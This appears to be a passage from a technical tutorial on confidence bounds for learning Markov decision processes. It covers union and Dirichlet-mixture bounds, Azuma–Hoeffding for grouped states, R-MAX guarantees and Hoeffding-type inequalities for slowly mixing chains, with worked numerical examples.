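One factor of t inside the logarithm accounts for the random count. The other six make the failure probability fall so quickly with t that its sum over the later part of a long run is very small. The exponent 7 becomes a factor outside the logarithm, where multiplying it by 2 gives the 14.

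These constants matter a good deal in practice. For the pump, with 5 conditions and 2 actions, after a million steps and 1000 visits to a pair, the first formula gives 0.47 and the rounded one 1.18. Two distributions can never be more than 2 apart, so at that point UCRL2's published radius rules out rather little. If we ask only that one pair's interval hold at every count up to a million, with δ = 0.01, the radius is

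√(2(ln 30 + ln(10⁶/0.01))/1000) ≈ 0.209.

The union bound itself thus widens the radius fairly little, and it does not need a horizon. If we give the count n the share δ/(n(n + 1)), the shares add up to δ over all n from 1 to infinity. At n = 1000 this share is almost a millionth of δ, so the radius is again 0.209, and it now holds for a run of any length.

### A single bound for all sample sizes

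A union bound treats the estimates at 1000 and 1001 samples as if they could fail separately, though they share all but one sample. A martingale argument avoids this. Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity*, give such an argument for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

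KL(p̂, p) = Σ p̂(s') ln(p̂(s')/p(s')),

where the sum runs over the successors with p̂(s') > 0. The divergence is zero when p̂ = p and positive otherwise. Pinsker's inequality converts it into an L1 distance, which is at most √(2·KL).

Let x₁, x₂, … be independent draws from p, and let q be any other distribution on the same S successors. Consider the product

Lₙ(q) = q(x₁)/p(x₁) × … × q(xₙ)/p(xₙ).

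Given the earlier draws, the next factor has mean Σ p(x)·q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1. The product therefore starts at 1 and, at each step, its expected next value is its present value. It is a martingale, and it behaves like the fortune of a gambler in a fair game who bets that the draws come from q. In terms of the empirical distribution,

Lₙ(q) = exp(n·KL(p̂, p) − n·KL(p̂, q)).

The gambler does best with q = p̂, but p̂ is unknown when the game begins. So the proof spreads the initial stake evenly over all possible q. The technical name for this even spread is the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, and it accounts for the name "Dirichlet mixture". The average fortune Mₙ is still a martingale that starts at 1. The integral has a closed form:

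Mₙ = exp(n·KL(p̂, p) + n·H(p̂)) / (W·C).

Here H(p̂) = −Σ p̂(s') ln p̂(s') is the entropy of the empirical distribution, and W is the number of distinct orderings of the observed successors. C is the number of ways to divide n records among S successors, which is the binomial coefficient "n + S − 1 choose S − 1".

Two simple bounds remove W and C. If the draws came from p̂ itself, each of the W orders would have probability exp(−n·H(p̂)), and together these probabilities cannot exceed 1, so W ≤ exp(n·H(p̂)). The standard bound on binomial coefficients gives C ≤ (e(1 + n/(S − 1)))^(S−1). Therefore

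Mₙ ≥ exp(n·KL(p̂, p)) / (e(1 + n/(S − 1)))^(S−1).

(In the published proof this line lacks a minus sign in the exponent and so multiplies where it should divide. The final result is correct.)

The last step uses Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If a nonnegative martingale starts at 1, the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing as soon as the fortune reaches 1/δ. The game is still fair under this rule, so the expected fortune at any later time is at most 1, and by Markov's inequality the probability that it is 1/δ or more is at most δ. Markov's inequality alone would cover only one fixed n, but a gambler who has stopped keeps the fortune, so the bound covers every n at once.

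If Mₙ stays below 1/δ for all n, taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all n simultaneously,

n·KL(p̂, p) ≤ ln(1/δ) + (S − 1) ln(e(1 + n/(S − 1))).

Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, need only a few more lines of proof to handle a single trajectory. Let p̂[n] be the estimate from the first n entries of the pre-drawn list for (s,a). At any step, the empirical model for that pair is p̂[N], where N is the current visit count. If the inequality fails at a step where N = n, it fails for p̂[n]. The list is i.i.d., so the probability that the inequality fails for p̂[n] for at least one n is at most δ.

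Replacing δ with δ/(SA) makes the bound cover all pairs together. For the pump's ten pairs, the L1 radius at 1000 visits is then 0.257, and the bound holds at every moment of a run of any length. Jonsson and colleagues make the same transfer with Doob's optional skipping theorem, which says that the draws a gambler bets on stay i.i.d. if the gambler decides whether to bet on each one before seeing it.

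### Which radius to use

For one pair with 5 successors, 1000 samples and δ = 0.01, the four approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | Sample sizes covered | L1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size fixed beforehand | 1000 only | 0.127 |
| Union bound with a cap, as in MBIE | 1 to 1000 | 0.173 |
| Union bound up to a million | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.209 |
| Mixture bound, by Pinsker's inequality | all | 0.248 |

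The mixture is the most elaborate argument but gives the widest radius here, and the union bound with shares δ/(n(n + 1)) also covers all sample sizes, with a radius of 0.209. The mixture can still give a smaller radius when there are few successors, because it adds about ln n for each successor after the first, whereas the union bound adds 2 ln n once. With 2 successors, the mixture gives 0.158 and the union bound over sample sizes up to a million gives 0.196. With 20 successors, they give 0.446 and 0.254.

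Pinsker's inequality also loses much of the information in the KL bound. Suppose one of the pump's five conditions never appears as the next condition in the 1000 records. An L1 radius of 0.209 allows that condition a true probability of up to 0.104. The KL bound is 0.0307 at this sample size, and it allows at most 1 − exp(−0.0307), or 0.030. This large difference matters when the main concern is a rare successor, such as a breakdown. A planner can work with the KL set directly, but the optimisation is harder. Tuynman and colleagues suggest the L1 version as a substitute that takes less computation.

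The agent can also use the exact values of W and C instead of the simplified formula. W is much smaller than its bound when the records are spread over several successors. For counts of 700, 200, 50, 30 and 20, using the exact values reduces the limit on n·KL from 30.7 to 17.8, and the L1 radius to about 0.19. The agent then keeps every distribution p for which Mₙ is below 1/δ, and computing Mₙ takes only a few factorials.

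The law of the iterated logarithm suggests that a smaller radius is possible, since it requires only a ln ln n term where both methods have a multiple of ln n. A common way to get close is to group the sample sizes in blocks that double in length: 1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7, and so on. Ville's inequality covers a whole block at once, so δ has to be divided only among the blocks, and there are about log₂ n of them up to n. With shares δ/((j + 1)(j + 2)) for blocks numbered from j = 0, the radius is 0.161 at n = 1000 but jumps to 0.224 at n = 1024, where a new block starts, so the gain varies with n. The 2025 bound on transition estimates mentioned earlier has the form this construction needs, because it holds while the visit count lies between two set values.

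Published sample sizes can be much larger than these bounds require. Karabag and Topcu use a version of the L1 bound that allows for a random number of dependent samples. For an L1 error of 0.127 with 5 successors and δ = 0.01, their condition requires more than 100,000 records. The mixture bound requires about 4,600, the union bound over all counts about 3,000, and the bound for a sample size fixed in advance 1,000. Karabag and Topcu wanted a guarantee for the whole learning problem with the right order of growth, so the constants mattered little to them.

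A cap is best when the required accuracy is known and the agent can discard later data. A union bound is the natural choice for L1 intervals when there are many successors. The mixture is worth the extra work when there are few successors, when some of them are rare, or when the planner can use the KL set directly.

### Rules that decide when to stop

Time-uniform bounds are most useful to an agent that decides for itself when to stop sampling. Jonsson and colleagues developed theirs for a planner that calls a simulator and stops once its confidence intervals identify a nearly optimal action. They tested the planner on 200 random MDPs with two successors per action and a permitted failure rate of 10%, using narrower intervals than the theory prescribes. It never failed, and when the permitted loss was 0.2, the largest loss in any run was 0.0029. Even the narrower intervals were therefore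 much wider than necessary on these problems.

Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, apply the same kind of KL event to an agent that explores before it knows the rewards. The agent stops when an upper bound on its planning error, valid for every possible reward function, falls to half the tolerance. The stopping rule of Tuynman and colleagues works with any way of choosing actions, on a simulator or on a trajectory, and the probability that it stops with a policy worse than the tolerance allows is at most δ. It is not guaranteed to stop, because an agent that keeps trying the same state-action pair never will.

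Of the 2026 methods, Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal's counts only the first M visits, as R-MAX does, while Coester and Tudose's takes a union bound over the counts. Coester and Tudose also show why unequal counts do less harm than one might expect. In their problem, a policy's extra cost depends on the estimation error for each state multiplied by the share of time the chain spends there. Over 100,000 steps, a state with a 1% share gets about 1000 visits and a state with a 50% share gets about 50,000. The error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the count, so it is about seven times larger for the rare state. After multiplying by the shares, however, the rare state's contribution is about seven times smaller.

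### A correction in the verification of unknown systems

Verification means establishing a guarantee about a system, for instance on the highest probability with which any policy can reach a set of target states. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for the case where the transition probabilities are unknown and only sampled runs are available. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target, tightens them as it collects sampled successor states, and stops when the two are close enough at the initial state. It derives from delayed Q-learning, which stores a few values for each state-action pair instead of an estimated model.

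The paper is a thorough revision of a conference paper from about a decade earlier, and it lists the errors found in the original. Some proofs there were for slightly different algorithms from the ones presented. Lemma 16 was false, since the algorithm may never settle on a nearly optimal strategy, and its proof contained a statistical error. The proof applied a Chernoff bound, which requires independence, to a series of indicators, each equal to 1 if the algorithm took a particular action during a certain interval of time. These indicators depend on one another, because what the algorithm sees in one interval affects what it does in the next. Brázdil and colleagues report a similar mistake with Hoeffding's inequality at the same point in the original paper on delayed Q-learning, and add that their new proof strategy would work there too.

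The mistake was thus about how *often* the agent takes an action, and not about what follows when it does. The pre-drawn lists are no help with that, since they make successors independent and leave the agent's choices as dependent as before. What one can use is the probability of each visit given the history. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the agent visits the pair in interval i and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the probability of such a visit given everything before the interval. Jonsson and colleagues quote the following inequality, which they use to control their visit counts: with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n at once,

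X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ (p₁ + … + pₙ)/2 − ln(1/δ).

This follows from Ville's inequality. Given the history, the mean of exp(pᵢ/2 − Xᵢ) is exp(pᵢ/2)·(1 − pᵢ + pᵢ/e), which is at most exp(pᵢ/2 − 0.63pᵢ) and hence at most 1. The product of these factors is a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ.

The argument does not assume independence. If the operator's habits and the state of the pump leave at least a 10% chance of a run in condition 1 each day, whatever happened on earlier days, then a log of 10,000 days contains at least 495 such runs with probability 0.99.

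## An agent that sees groups of states instead of states

In the cases so far, the difficulty was how often the agent visits a state-action pair. The successor at each visit was still a fresh draw from the same distribution p(·|s,a). An agent that keeps a single record for several states can no longer rely on this, because those states may have different transition probabilities. A realistic problem can have far more states than anyone could visit a thousand times each, so the agent often has little choice. The pump operator, for example, writes "condition 1" for any pump that looks new, and some of those pumps may have a worn bearing that she cannot see.

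Such a grouping is usually called a state abstraction, a function φ that assigns each state s to a group φ(s). The environment is still an MDP over the original states, but the agent sees only the group. It counts how often action a, taken in any state of one group, led to each group.

### Two states that look the same

Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four states and one action. The agent records states 1 and 2 both as A, state 3 as B and state 4 as C. State 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.6 and to state 4 with probability 0.4. For state 2 these probabilities are reversed. State 3 always leads to state 1, and state 4 always leads to state 2. The example could describe a machine that produces one batch at a time. A good batch (B) leaves the machine well adjusted (state 1), a bad batch (C) leaves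 it badly adjusted (state 2), and the two settings look the same from the outside.

The run starts in state 1, and the agent wants to know how often A leads to B. The first recorded transition goes to B with probability 0.6. The second goes to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, because the machine is in state 1 if the first batch was good and in state 2 if it was bad. If the two records were independent, both would be B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The true probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, since a first B puts the machine back in state 1. (The preprint prints the product as 0.321. The slip makes no difference to the argument, and it survives in Starre's 2025 dissertation.)

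Variation in the number of visits has no effect here, because the chain is in A at every second step and a log of 200 steps always contains exactly 100 visits to A. If A were a single recurrent state under a fixed policy, this constant count would be enough to make the 100 successors an i.i.d. sample.

The gap between 0.36 and 0.312 is small, but it becomes much larger in the same chain if 0.6 is replaced with 0.99 and 0.4 with 0.01. The first 100 samples are then all B with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, whereas the product of the 100 separate probabilities of B is less than 10⁻¹⁵. By symmetry, half of all successors are B in the long run. An analyst who takes 1/2 as the true value and treats the records as independent would use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability of an error of 0.5 by 2 exp(−50), or about 4 × 10⁻²². In the three-state chain, the logs that broke Hoeffding's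 inequality were so rare that their share of all logs stayed within the bound, but here more than a third of all logs have an error of 0.5.

### Where the earlier proofs break down

The proof of Claim C1 used the fact that the i-th successor on a list has probability p(yᵢ|s,a), regardless of what happened before. When the agent sees only groups, this probability is p(yᵢ|x,a), where x is the hidden state at the i-th visit, and x depends on the earlier successors.

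One could replace this term with its largest value over the states in the group. In the original chain that value is 0.6 for both B and C. These add up to 1.2, so the patched claim is weaker than the old one by a factor of 1.2 per visit, or about 80 million after 100 visits.

Starre (2025), in *Lost in abstraction*, attributes the failure to grouped samples being both dependent and differently distributed. Independent samples from different distributions cause no difficulty, because Hoeffding's proof doesn't assume the distributions are the same. Strehl and Littman's argument covers dependent samples that share a single distribution.

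The construction with pre-drawn samples still works if each hidden state has its own list, but the margin is wider. An agent with 1000 records for A has read the first n₁ entries of the list for state 1 and the first n₂ of the list for state 2, where n₁ + n₂ = 1000. If we fix n₁ and n₂ beforehand, these are 1000 independent draws, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between the estimate and the average of the two rows (a row is the distribution p(·|s,a) of one state), weighted by n₁ and n₂. A union bound over the 1001 possible splits gives a margin of 0.078 for one probability at δ = 0.01, compared with 0.051 for a simulator. With twenty hidden states in the group, there are about 10⁴⁰ splits and the margin is 0.22. The agent also may not know how many hidden states there are, which it needs to count the splits.

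### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

A martingale argument avoids this loss. It requires the following version of Azuma's inequality, which is slightly more general than the one in the first section.

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be a martingale difference sequence. Suppose that, given the history before it, each Zᵢ lies in some interval of length w. The position of the interval may depend on the history, but the length may not. Then for every x > 0

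P(Z₁ + … + Zₙ ≥ x) ≤ exp(−2x²/(nw²)).

For terms of absolute value at most 1, w is 2 and this is the earlier version.

The proof begins like Hoeffding's. Write Sₙ for the sum. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(Sₙ ≥ x) ≤ exp(−λx) · E[exp(λSₙ)].

Hoeffding now splits the expectation into n factors, which requires independence. Instead, we take off the last term only. Given the history before Zₙ, the sum of the earlier terms is a known number, so it can come out of the conditional expectation:

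E[exp(λSₙ)] = E[exp(λSₙ₋₁) · E[exp(λZₙ) | history]].

The variable Z in the inner expectation has mean zero and lies in an interval of length w, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expectation by exp(λ²w²/8). To prove the lemma, we can bound ln E[exp(λZ)] as a function of λ. The function and its slope are both zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of Z under a reweighted distribution on the same interval, and any distribution on that interval has variance at most w²/4. Integrating twice bounds the function by λ²w²/8.

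This bound is the same number for every history, so it too can come out of the expectation:

E[exp(λSₙ)] ≤ exp(λ²w²/8) · E[exp(λSₙ₋₁)].

Taking off the remaining terms in the same way gives E[exp(λSₙ)] ≤ exp(nλ²w²/8). The choice λ = 4x/(nw²) then produces the stated bound. ∎

The history may change the distribution of the next term, including its shape and position, as long as the mean stays at zero and the interval does not get longer. A hidden state that affects the next successor is one such influence.

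### Applying it to the grouped counts

Fix a group, an action and a set U of successor groups. Let Xᵢ be the hidden state at the i-th visit and let qᵢ be the probability that the successor of Xᵢ falls in U. Define

Zᵢ = 1 − qᵢ if the i-th successor falls in U, and Zᵢ = −qᵢ otherwise.

The history here includes the hidden states. The agent never sees them, but we can include them because they appear only in the proof and the agent's choices depend on part of this history. Given everything up to the i-th visit, including Xᵢ, Zᵢ has mean zero by the Markov property of the underlying process. If the i-th visit never happens, its term is set to 0, as Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal do.

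The term Zᵢ lies between −qᵢ and 1 − qᵢ, an interval that shifts with the hidden state but always has length 1. Over N visits, the terms add up to N times the difference between the recorded share of successors in U and the average of the qᵢ. By the inequality with w = 1 and x = Nε/2, the probability that the recorded share exceeds that average by ε/2 or more is therefore at most exp(−Nε²/2).

With G groups, the same union bound over sets as in the proof of Weissman's bound gives, for any fixed N,

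P(at least N visits take place and ‖p̂ − p̄‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^G − 2) exp(−Nε²/2),

where p̂ is the estimate from the first N records and p̄ is the average of the rows of X₁, …, X_N. This is Weissman's bound for independent draws, with the same constants. For 5 groups, N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the radius is again 0.127. The union bound over all visit counts carries over too, so an agent that recomputes its interval after every sample can use the same 0.209 as before.

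Starre and colleagues prove a weaker inequality, with Nε²/8 in the exponent and 2^G in front. They use vectors z with an entry of +1 or −1 for each group instead of sets, and their i-th term is z at the recorded successor minus the mean of z given Xᵢ. The absolute value of this term can come close to 2, so they apply the inequality for terms between −2 and 2, an interval of length 4. But once we know the hidden state, the mean is fixed and z at the successor is either 1 or −1, so the term lies in an interval of length 2. With w = 2, the exponent is again Nε²/2.

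The weaker bound doubles the radius in the example to 0.254 and quadruples the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. Dependence does not require more samples, but the weaker bound suggests that it does, because the same preprint proves a bound with Nε²/2 for samples that are independent but differently distributed. The sharper bound also shows that the preprint's lemma on the required number of samples is correct as stated, with a factor of 2, although its proof arrives at 8.

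### A target that depends on the run

The average p̄ weights the rows of the hidden states by how often this run visited them, so the quantity being estimated is itself random, and the agent cannot compute it. Here are three possible logs of 100 visits to A in the chain with 0.99 and 0.01.

| Successors, in order | Visits to state 1 | Visits to state 2 | p̄ for B | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
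| 100 B | 100 | 0 | 0.990 | 1.00 |
| 89 B, then 11 C | 90 | 10 | 0.892 | 0.89 |
| 50 B, then 50 C | 51 | 49 | 0.510 | 0.50 |

In all three logs, each estimate is within about 0.01 of its own target, although the targets range from 0.51 to 0.99. The 37% of logs that contain only B are off by 0.5 only if the analyst uses them to estimate the long-run share.

The estimate for a group has a fixed target only if the weights on the group's hidden states are fixed. With a simulator, the caller can fix the weights by choosing which hidden state to query. If she queries states 1 and 2 equally often, the target for B is 1/2. Starre points out that on a trajectory, no fixed set of weights can serve as the ground truth. Two agents that follow different policies in the same environment can reach different estimates for the same group, and both can be accurate. The weights can also keep changing as long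 as an agent's policy does.

An accurate estimate of p̄ may still give bad predictions. In the third log, the last recorded successor was C, so the machine is now in state 2. From there, the next successor is B with probability 0.01, but the estimate is 0.50.

### What the estimate is good for

Planning with grouped states is safe only if the states in each group behave alike. Starre and colleagues assume the standard condition that, for any two states in the same group and any action, the rewards differ by at most η_R and the probabilities of moving to any given group differ by at most η_T. Every weighted average of the group's rows then lies within η_T of each state's own row, entry by entry, so when η_T is small, it matters little which weights the run produced. In the original four-state chain, η_T is 0.2. If its probabilities are changed to 0.99 and 0.01, η_T is 0.98, and the condition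 rules out almost nothing.

One can turn any choice of weights into an MDP whose states are the groups, and plan in that. The dissertation shows that the resulting policy loses, in total discounted reward and compared with the best policy that sees the true states, at most

2η_R/(1 − γ) + 2γη_T·G·R_max/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward for one step. The bound holds for every set of weights, and so for the random ones that a trajectory supplies. It is demanding, though. With 5 groups, γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and no difference in rewards within a group, η_T = 0.01 gives a loss of up to 9 out of a possible 10. To get the bound below 1, the states in a group must have transition probabilities within about 0.001 of each other.

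### R-MAX with grouped states

Together, these two results give a guarantee for R-MAX, which treats a pair as highly rewarding until it has been visited a set number of times. The grouped version counts visits and builds its model over groups instead of states, but is otherwise the same. Starre and colleagues assume that every policy keeps returning to every state and that rewards are deterministic. All states in a group also have the same reward function, so η_R contributes nothing, although it appears in the theorem.

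Let T be the number of steps that the best policy needs before its expected average reward is within ε of its long-run value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the grouped R-MAX achieves an average reward per step of at least

Opt − 2ε − 3g/T, where g = Tη_R + T(T − 1)η_T·G/2,

within a number of steps that is polynomial in G, A, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. Opt is the best average reward that a policy can achieve within T steps, up to ε. Without the grouping, the loss is only 2ε but the number of steps grows with S, the number of true states, which may be far larger than G.

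The term 3g/T is the penalty for grouping unlike states, and more data does not reduce it. With T = 20, G = 5, η_T = 0.001, η_R = 0 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 0.14. The main text of the preprint and the theorem in the dissertation give the penalty as 3g, which would be 2.85 here and make the guarantee empty. The preprint's appendix divides by T, which is correct because the proof bounds the total reward over T steps and then converts it to an average.

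The number of steps may be polynomial, but it is large. For these values of T and G, with two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the preprint's formula requires about 37 million visits to each group-action pair.

One step in Starre and colleagues' proof resembles the mistake that Brázdil and colleagues corrected in the verification of unknown systems. The proof divides the run into trials of T steps, counts the trials in which the agent meets a pair it has not yet sampled enough, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to this count. But R-MAX changes its policy as it learns, which makes the trials dependent. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality repairs the step without changing any numbers. In the trials concerned, the chance of such a meeting is at least 3ε/8 given everything before the trial. The difference between the outcome (1 if the meeting occurs, 0 if not) and its conditional probability has mean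 zero and lies in an interval of length 1.

A less strict grouping combines states when each action has nearly the same long-run value in all of them, even if it leads to different places. David Abel and colleagues had shown with an example of such a grouping that R-MAX can lose its original guarantee. Starre argues, with a proof sketch, that a guarantee with an added penalty also extends to these groupings. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the preprint, presents the R-MAX result as the first performance guarantee for a model-based agent that sees only groups.

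### An objection to an earlier analysis

That claim of priority needs some explanation, because Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko (2014), in *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, had already analysed a harder version of the problem. Their learner has several candidate groupings and does not know how good any of them is. For each grouping it builds a set of plausible MDPs around its estimates, with L1 radius

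ε̃ + √(2G ln(48GAt³/δ)/N),

where t is the current time and ε̃ is a guess at the error that the grouping introduces. The learner picks the grouping and the policy that promise the most reward, after a deduction for complexity. Whenever the rewards fall too far short of the promise, it doubles ε̃ for that grouping.

Starre and colleagues object that this analysis relies on Weissman's L1 bound, although the records of a grouped state are not i.i.d. The objection is correct on that narrow point. Ortner and colleagues describe the radius as "inspired by" bounds that would hold if the grouped process were Markov, and allow for groupings where it is not. There seems to be no published reply.

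Weissman's bound was the wrong one to cite, but the inequality derived above has the same form and closes the gap. Ortner and colleagues define the true error ε of a grouping so that the rows of all states in a group lie within ε of a common reference row in L1 distance. Any average of these rows, including the average over the visits in this run, is then also within ε of the reference row. The estimate is close to that average with the same probability as for independent draws, so the reference row belongs to the plausible set whenever the guess ε̃ is at least ε. The radius is also large enough for a union bound over all visit counts up to t, so this part of the analysis holds with its original constants.

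The 2014 paper also shows how much of the penalty is unavoidable. It measures performance by regret, the reward the learner misses compared with an agent that knows the true MDP and acts optimally in it. The regret bound contains terms that grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, plus a term proportional to D × ε per step. Here D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps to get from one state to another by the fastest route.

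Ortner and colleagues prove that the best average reward in a grouped MDP differs from that in the true MDP by at most ε(D + 1), and give an example in which the difference exceeds εD/56. One of the example's three states gives a reward of 1, and the grouping merges the other two. With D = 20 and ε = 0.1, the best average reward is 0.545 in the true MDP and 0.5 in the grouped one. A policy that is optimal in the grouped MDP can keep losing reward of order εD at every step when it runs in the true MDP.

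## A slowly mixing chain, and data logged by a policy with memory

An agent that could not tell two states apart drew wrong conclusions from the four-state chain with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. An analyst who sees every state can also go wrong when a chain rarely changes state, depending on what she wants to know. For example, each hour at a site might be either calm (state 1) or windy (state 2). The weather changes from one hour to the next with probability 0.01, so in the long run half of all hours are calm. The analyst wants to estimate this long-run share from a log of 10,000 hours, a little over a year.

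If she treats the hours as independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of √(ln(40)/20,000), or about 0.014. But the standard error of the share is about 0.05, so her interval contains the true value in only about a fifth of such logs.

Neighbouring hours largely repeat one another. The correlation between two hours that lie k steps apart is 0.98^k, because a change has the same 0.01 chance in either direction and each step therefore removes 2% of what was left. For independent hours, the variance of the average over n hours would be 0.25/n. In a long log the correlations multiply it by

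1 + 2(0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ + …) = (1 + 0.98)/(1 − 0.98) = 99.

The log therefore has an effective sample size of about 100, meaning that about 100 independent draws would estimate the share equally well. One more hour in the middle of a long calm spell adds almost no information about the share.

### The same log and the transition probabilities

Suppose the analyst instead wants the probability that a windy hour follows a calm one. She has about 5000 calm hours, and the hour after each is a fresh draw, so the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/5000), or about 0.0014, the same as with 5000 simulator calls. The persistence of the weather affects only the number of calm hours in the log, which has a standard deviation of about 500, compared with 50 if the hours were independent. The effect on the estimate is minor, since the standard error would be 0.0016 with 4000 calm hours and 0.0013 with 6000.

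The estimate of the share can be poor even when the transition probabilities that determine it have small absolute errors, because the share depends on the ratio of two small probabilities. If the chain leaves state 1 with probability p and state 2 with probability r, it spends a share r/(p + r) of its time in state 1. An error of 0.0014 in a probability of 0.01 is an error of 14%. Near p = r = 0.01, the error in the share is 25 times the difference between the errors in r and p. That difference has a standard error of 0.002, so the share has a standard error of 25 × 0.002 = 0.05, as before. A planner whose rewards depend on the long-run share therefore gains less from an accurate row than one would expect from the row's L1 error of 0.0028.

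Slow mixing also has little effect on tests of a transition matrix. In *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026) give a lower bound on the expected time a test needs to reject a false hypothesis about the matrix, when its probability of rejecting a true one is at most α. The main term is ln(1/α) divided by the KL divergence between the true and hypothesised rows, averaged over the time the chain spends in each state. Mixing affects only a correction that stays fixed as α shrinks. If the weather changes with probability 0.01 and the hypothesised probability is 0.02, the divergence is 0.0031 for both rows. Because the two divergences are equal, the correction is zero, and for α = 0.05 the bound is about 960 hours. Sethi and colleagues also construct a test that attains the bound as α goes to zero.

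*Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths* simulates a walker on a ring of ten positions. At each step the walker moves to a neighbour with some probability and otherwise stays put, and each data set contains 200 runs of 200 steps. When the walker moves less often, the estimates of the share of time it spends at each position get worse, but the estimates of the transition matrix get slightly better. Likewise, the paper's error bound for the matrix uses the raw number of steps, while its bound for the time shares uses a number reduced according to how slowly the chain mixes.

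### Mixing time and spectral gap

The mixing time measures how long a chain's starting state noticeably affects its distribution. Its definition uses the stationary distribution, which a step of the chain leaves unchanged and which here gives each state probability 1/2. It also uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is half their L1 distance. The mixing time is the first step at which the chain, from any starting state, is within total variation distance 1/4 of the stationary distribution. After t hours, a chain that started in calm weather is calm with probability 1/2 + 0.98^t/2, so its distance from the stationary distribution is 0.98^t/2. This first drops to 1/4 or below at t = 35, and by symmetry the same holds from the other state, so the mixing time is 35 hours.

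The largest eigenvalue of a transition matrix is always 1. For a reversible chain, one whose stationary runs look the same forwards and backwards, the spectral gap is 1 minus the second largest eigenvalue. The weather chain has eigenvalues 1 and 0.98, so its gap is 0.02. Paulin's *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (2012) introduced the pseudo-spectral gap for chains that are not reversible. For each k, k steps of the chain are combined with k steps of the time-reversed chain, and the spectral gap of the result is divided by k. The pseudo-spectral gap is the largest of these values. It is 1 when successive states are independent and about 0.04 for the weather chain.

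A finite chain is ergodic, and so has a finite mixing time, if every state can reach every other and the chain does not run through its states in a fixed cycle. Adding a tiny chance of a jump to a random state makes any chain ergodic, so Sethi and colleagues regard ergodicity as a mild assumption. But the jump may be so rare that the chain takes millions of steps to mix.

### Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains

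Versions of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains replace n with n/c, where c measures the dependence between steps. They compute c from different properties of the chain, and for a slowly mixing chain the resulting values differ greatly.

One approach turns the sum over the run into a martingale. Let f be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. We look for a function ω whose value in each state, minus its expected value one step later, equals f minus its long-run average. This condition is the Poisson equation. For the weather chain, ω is 25 in state 1 and −25 in state 2. From state 1 the expected next value is 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 × 25 = 24.5, and 25 − 24.5 = 0.5, as required. Summing over the run gives

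Σ (f(Xₜ) − 1/2) = Σ (ω(Xₜ₊₁) − E[ω(Xₜ₊₁) | Xₜ]) + ω(X₁) − ω(Xₙ₊₁).

The terms of the sum on the right form a martingale difference sequence, and each lies in an interval of length 50. The leftover term is at most 50 in total, or 0.005 per hour over the 10,000 hours. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the log is worth at least 10,000/50² = 4 independent draws.

Peter Glynn and Dirk Ormoneit published an inequality of this type in 2002. They assume a minorisation condition named after Wolfgang Doeblin: for some number of steps m, some λ > 0 and some fixed distribution φ, the distribution of the chain m steps ahead is at least λφ from every starting state. This is equivalent to drawing the state m steps ahead from φ with probability λ, regardless of the current state. The weather chain satisfies the condition with m = 1, λ = 0.02 and φ uniform. Apart from a small correction, c is (m/λ)², which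 is again 2500.

The condition fails for a chain that moves in a fixed cycle, although such a chain is very predictable. *A Hoeffding Inequality for Finite State Markov Chains* (Moulos, 2020) requires only that every state can reach every other. The proof bounds how much the present state can change the expected total of f over the rest of the run. If f is between 0 and 1, the expected totals for chains starting in x and y differ by at most the expected travel time from x to y, because the chain that starts in x eventually reaches y and from then on behaves like one that started there. The factor c is the square of the longest such travel time, called the maximum hitting time. For a chain that always switches between two states, the maximum hitting time is 1 and the bound is exactly Hoeffding's.

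For the weather chain, the maximum hitting time is 100, so c is 10,000 and the whole log counts as a single draw. But the current state changes the expected total by only 50, because calm and windy hours are equally common after the first change. Even independent coin tosses, treated as a two-state chain, count as only n/4 draws for n tosses under Moulos's bound, because the hitting time is 2.

Most of the loss comes from using the range of the martingale terms instead of their variance. The term is 0.5 or −0.5 in 99 hours out of 100, and 49.5 or −49.5 when the weather changes. Its variance is 24.75, but the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality allows for the largest variance possible on an interval of length 50, which is 625. Freedman's inequality (1975) bounds sums of martingale differences using their variance and largest size, and gives a 95% margin of 0.146, not far above the 0.098 implied by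 the true standard error.

Spectral methods give slightly better bounds. For reversible chains, Carlos León and François Perron proved in 2004 that Hoeffding's bound holds with c = (1 + λ₂)/(1 − λ₂), where λ₂ is the second largest eigenvalue, provided it is not negative. For the weather chain c is 99, exactly the factor by which the variance grew. Paulin obtains similar bounds for chains that are not reversible. Two papers from 2018 pointed out a gap in some of the proofs for general state spaces, and a later version of Paulin's paper contains a correction.

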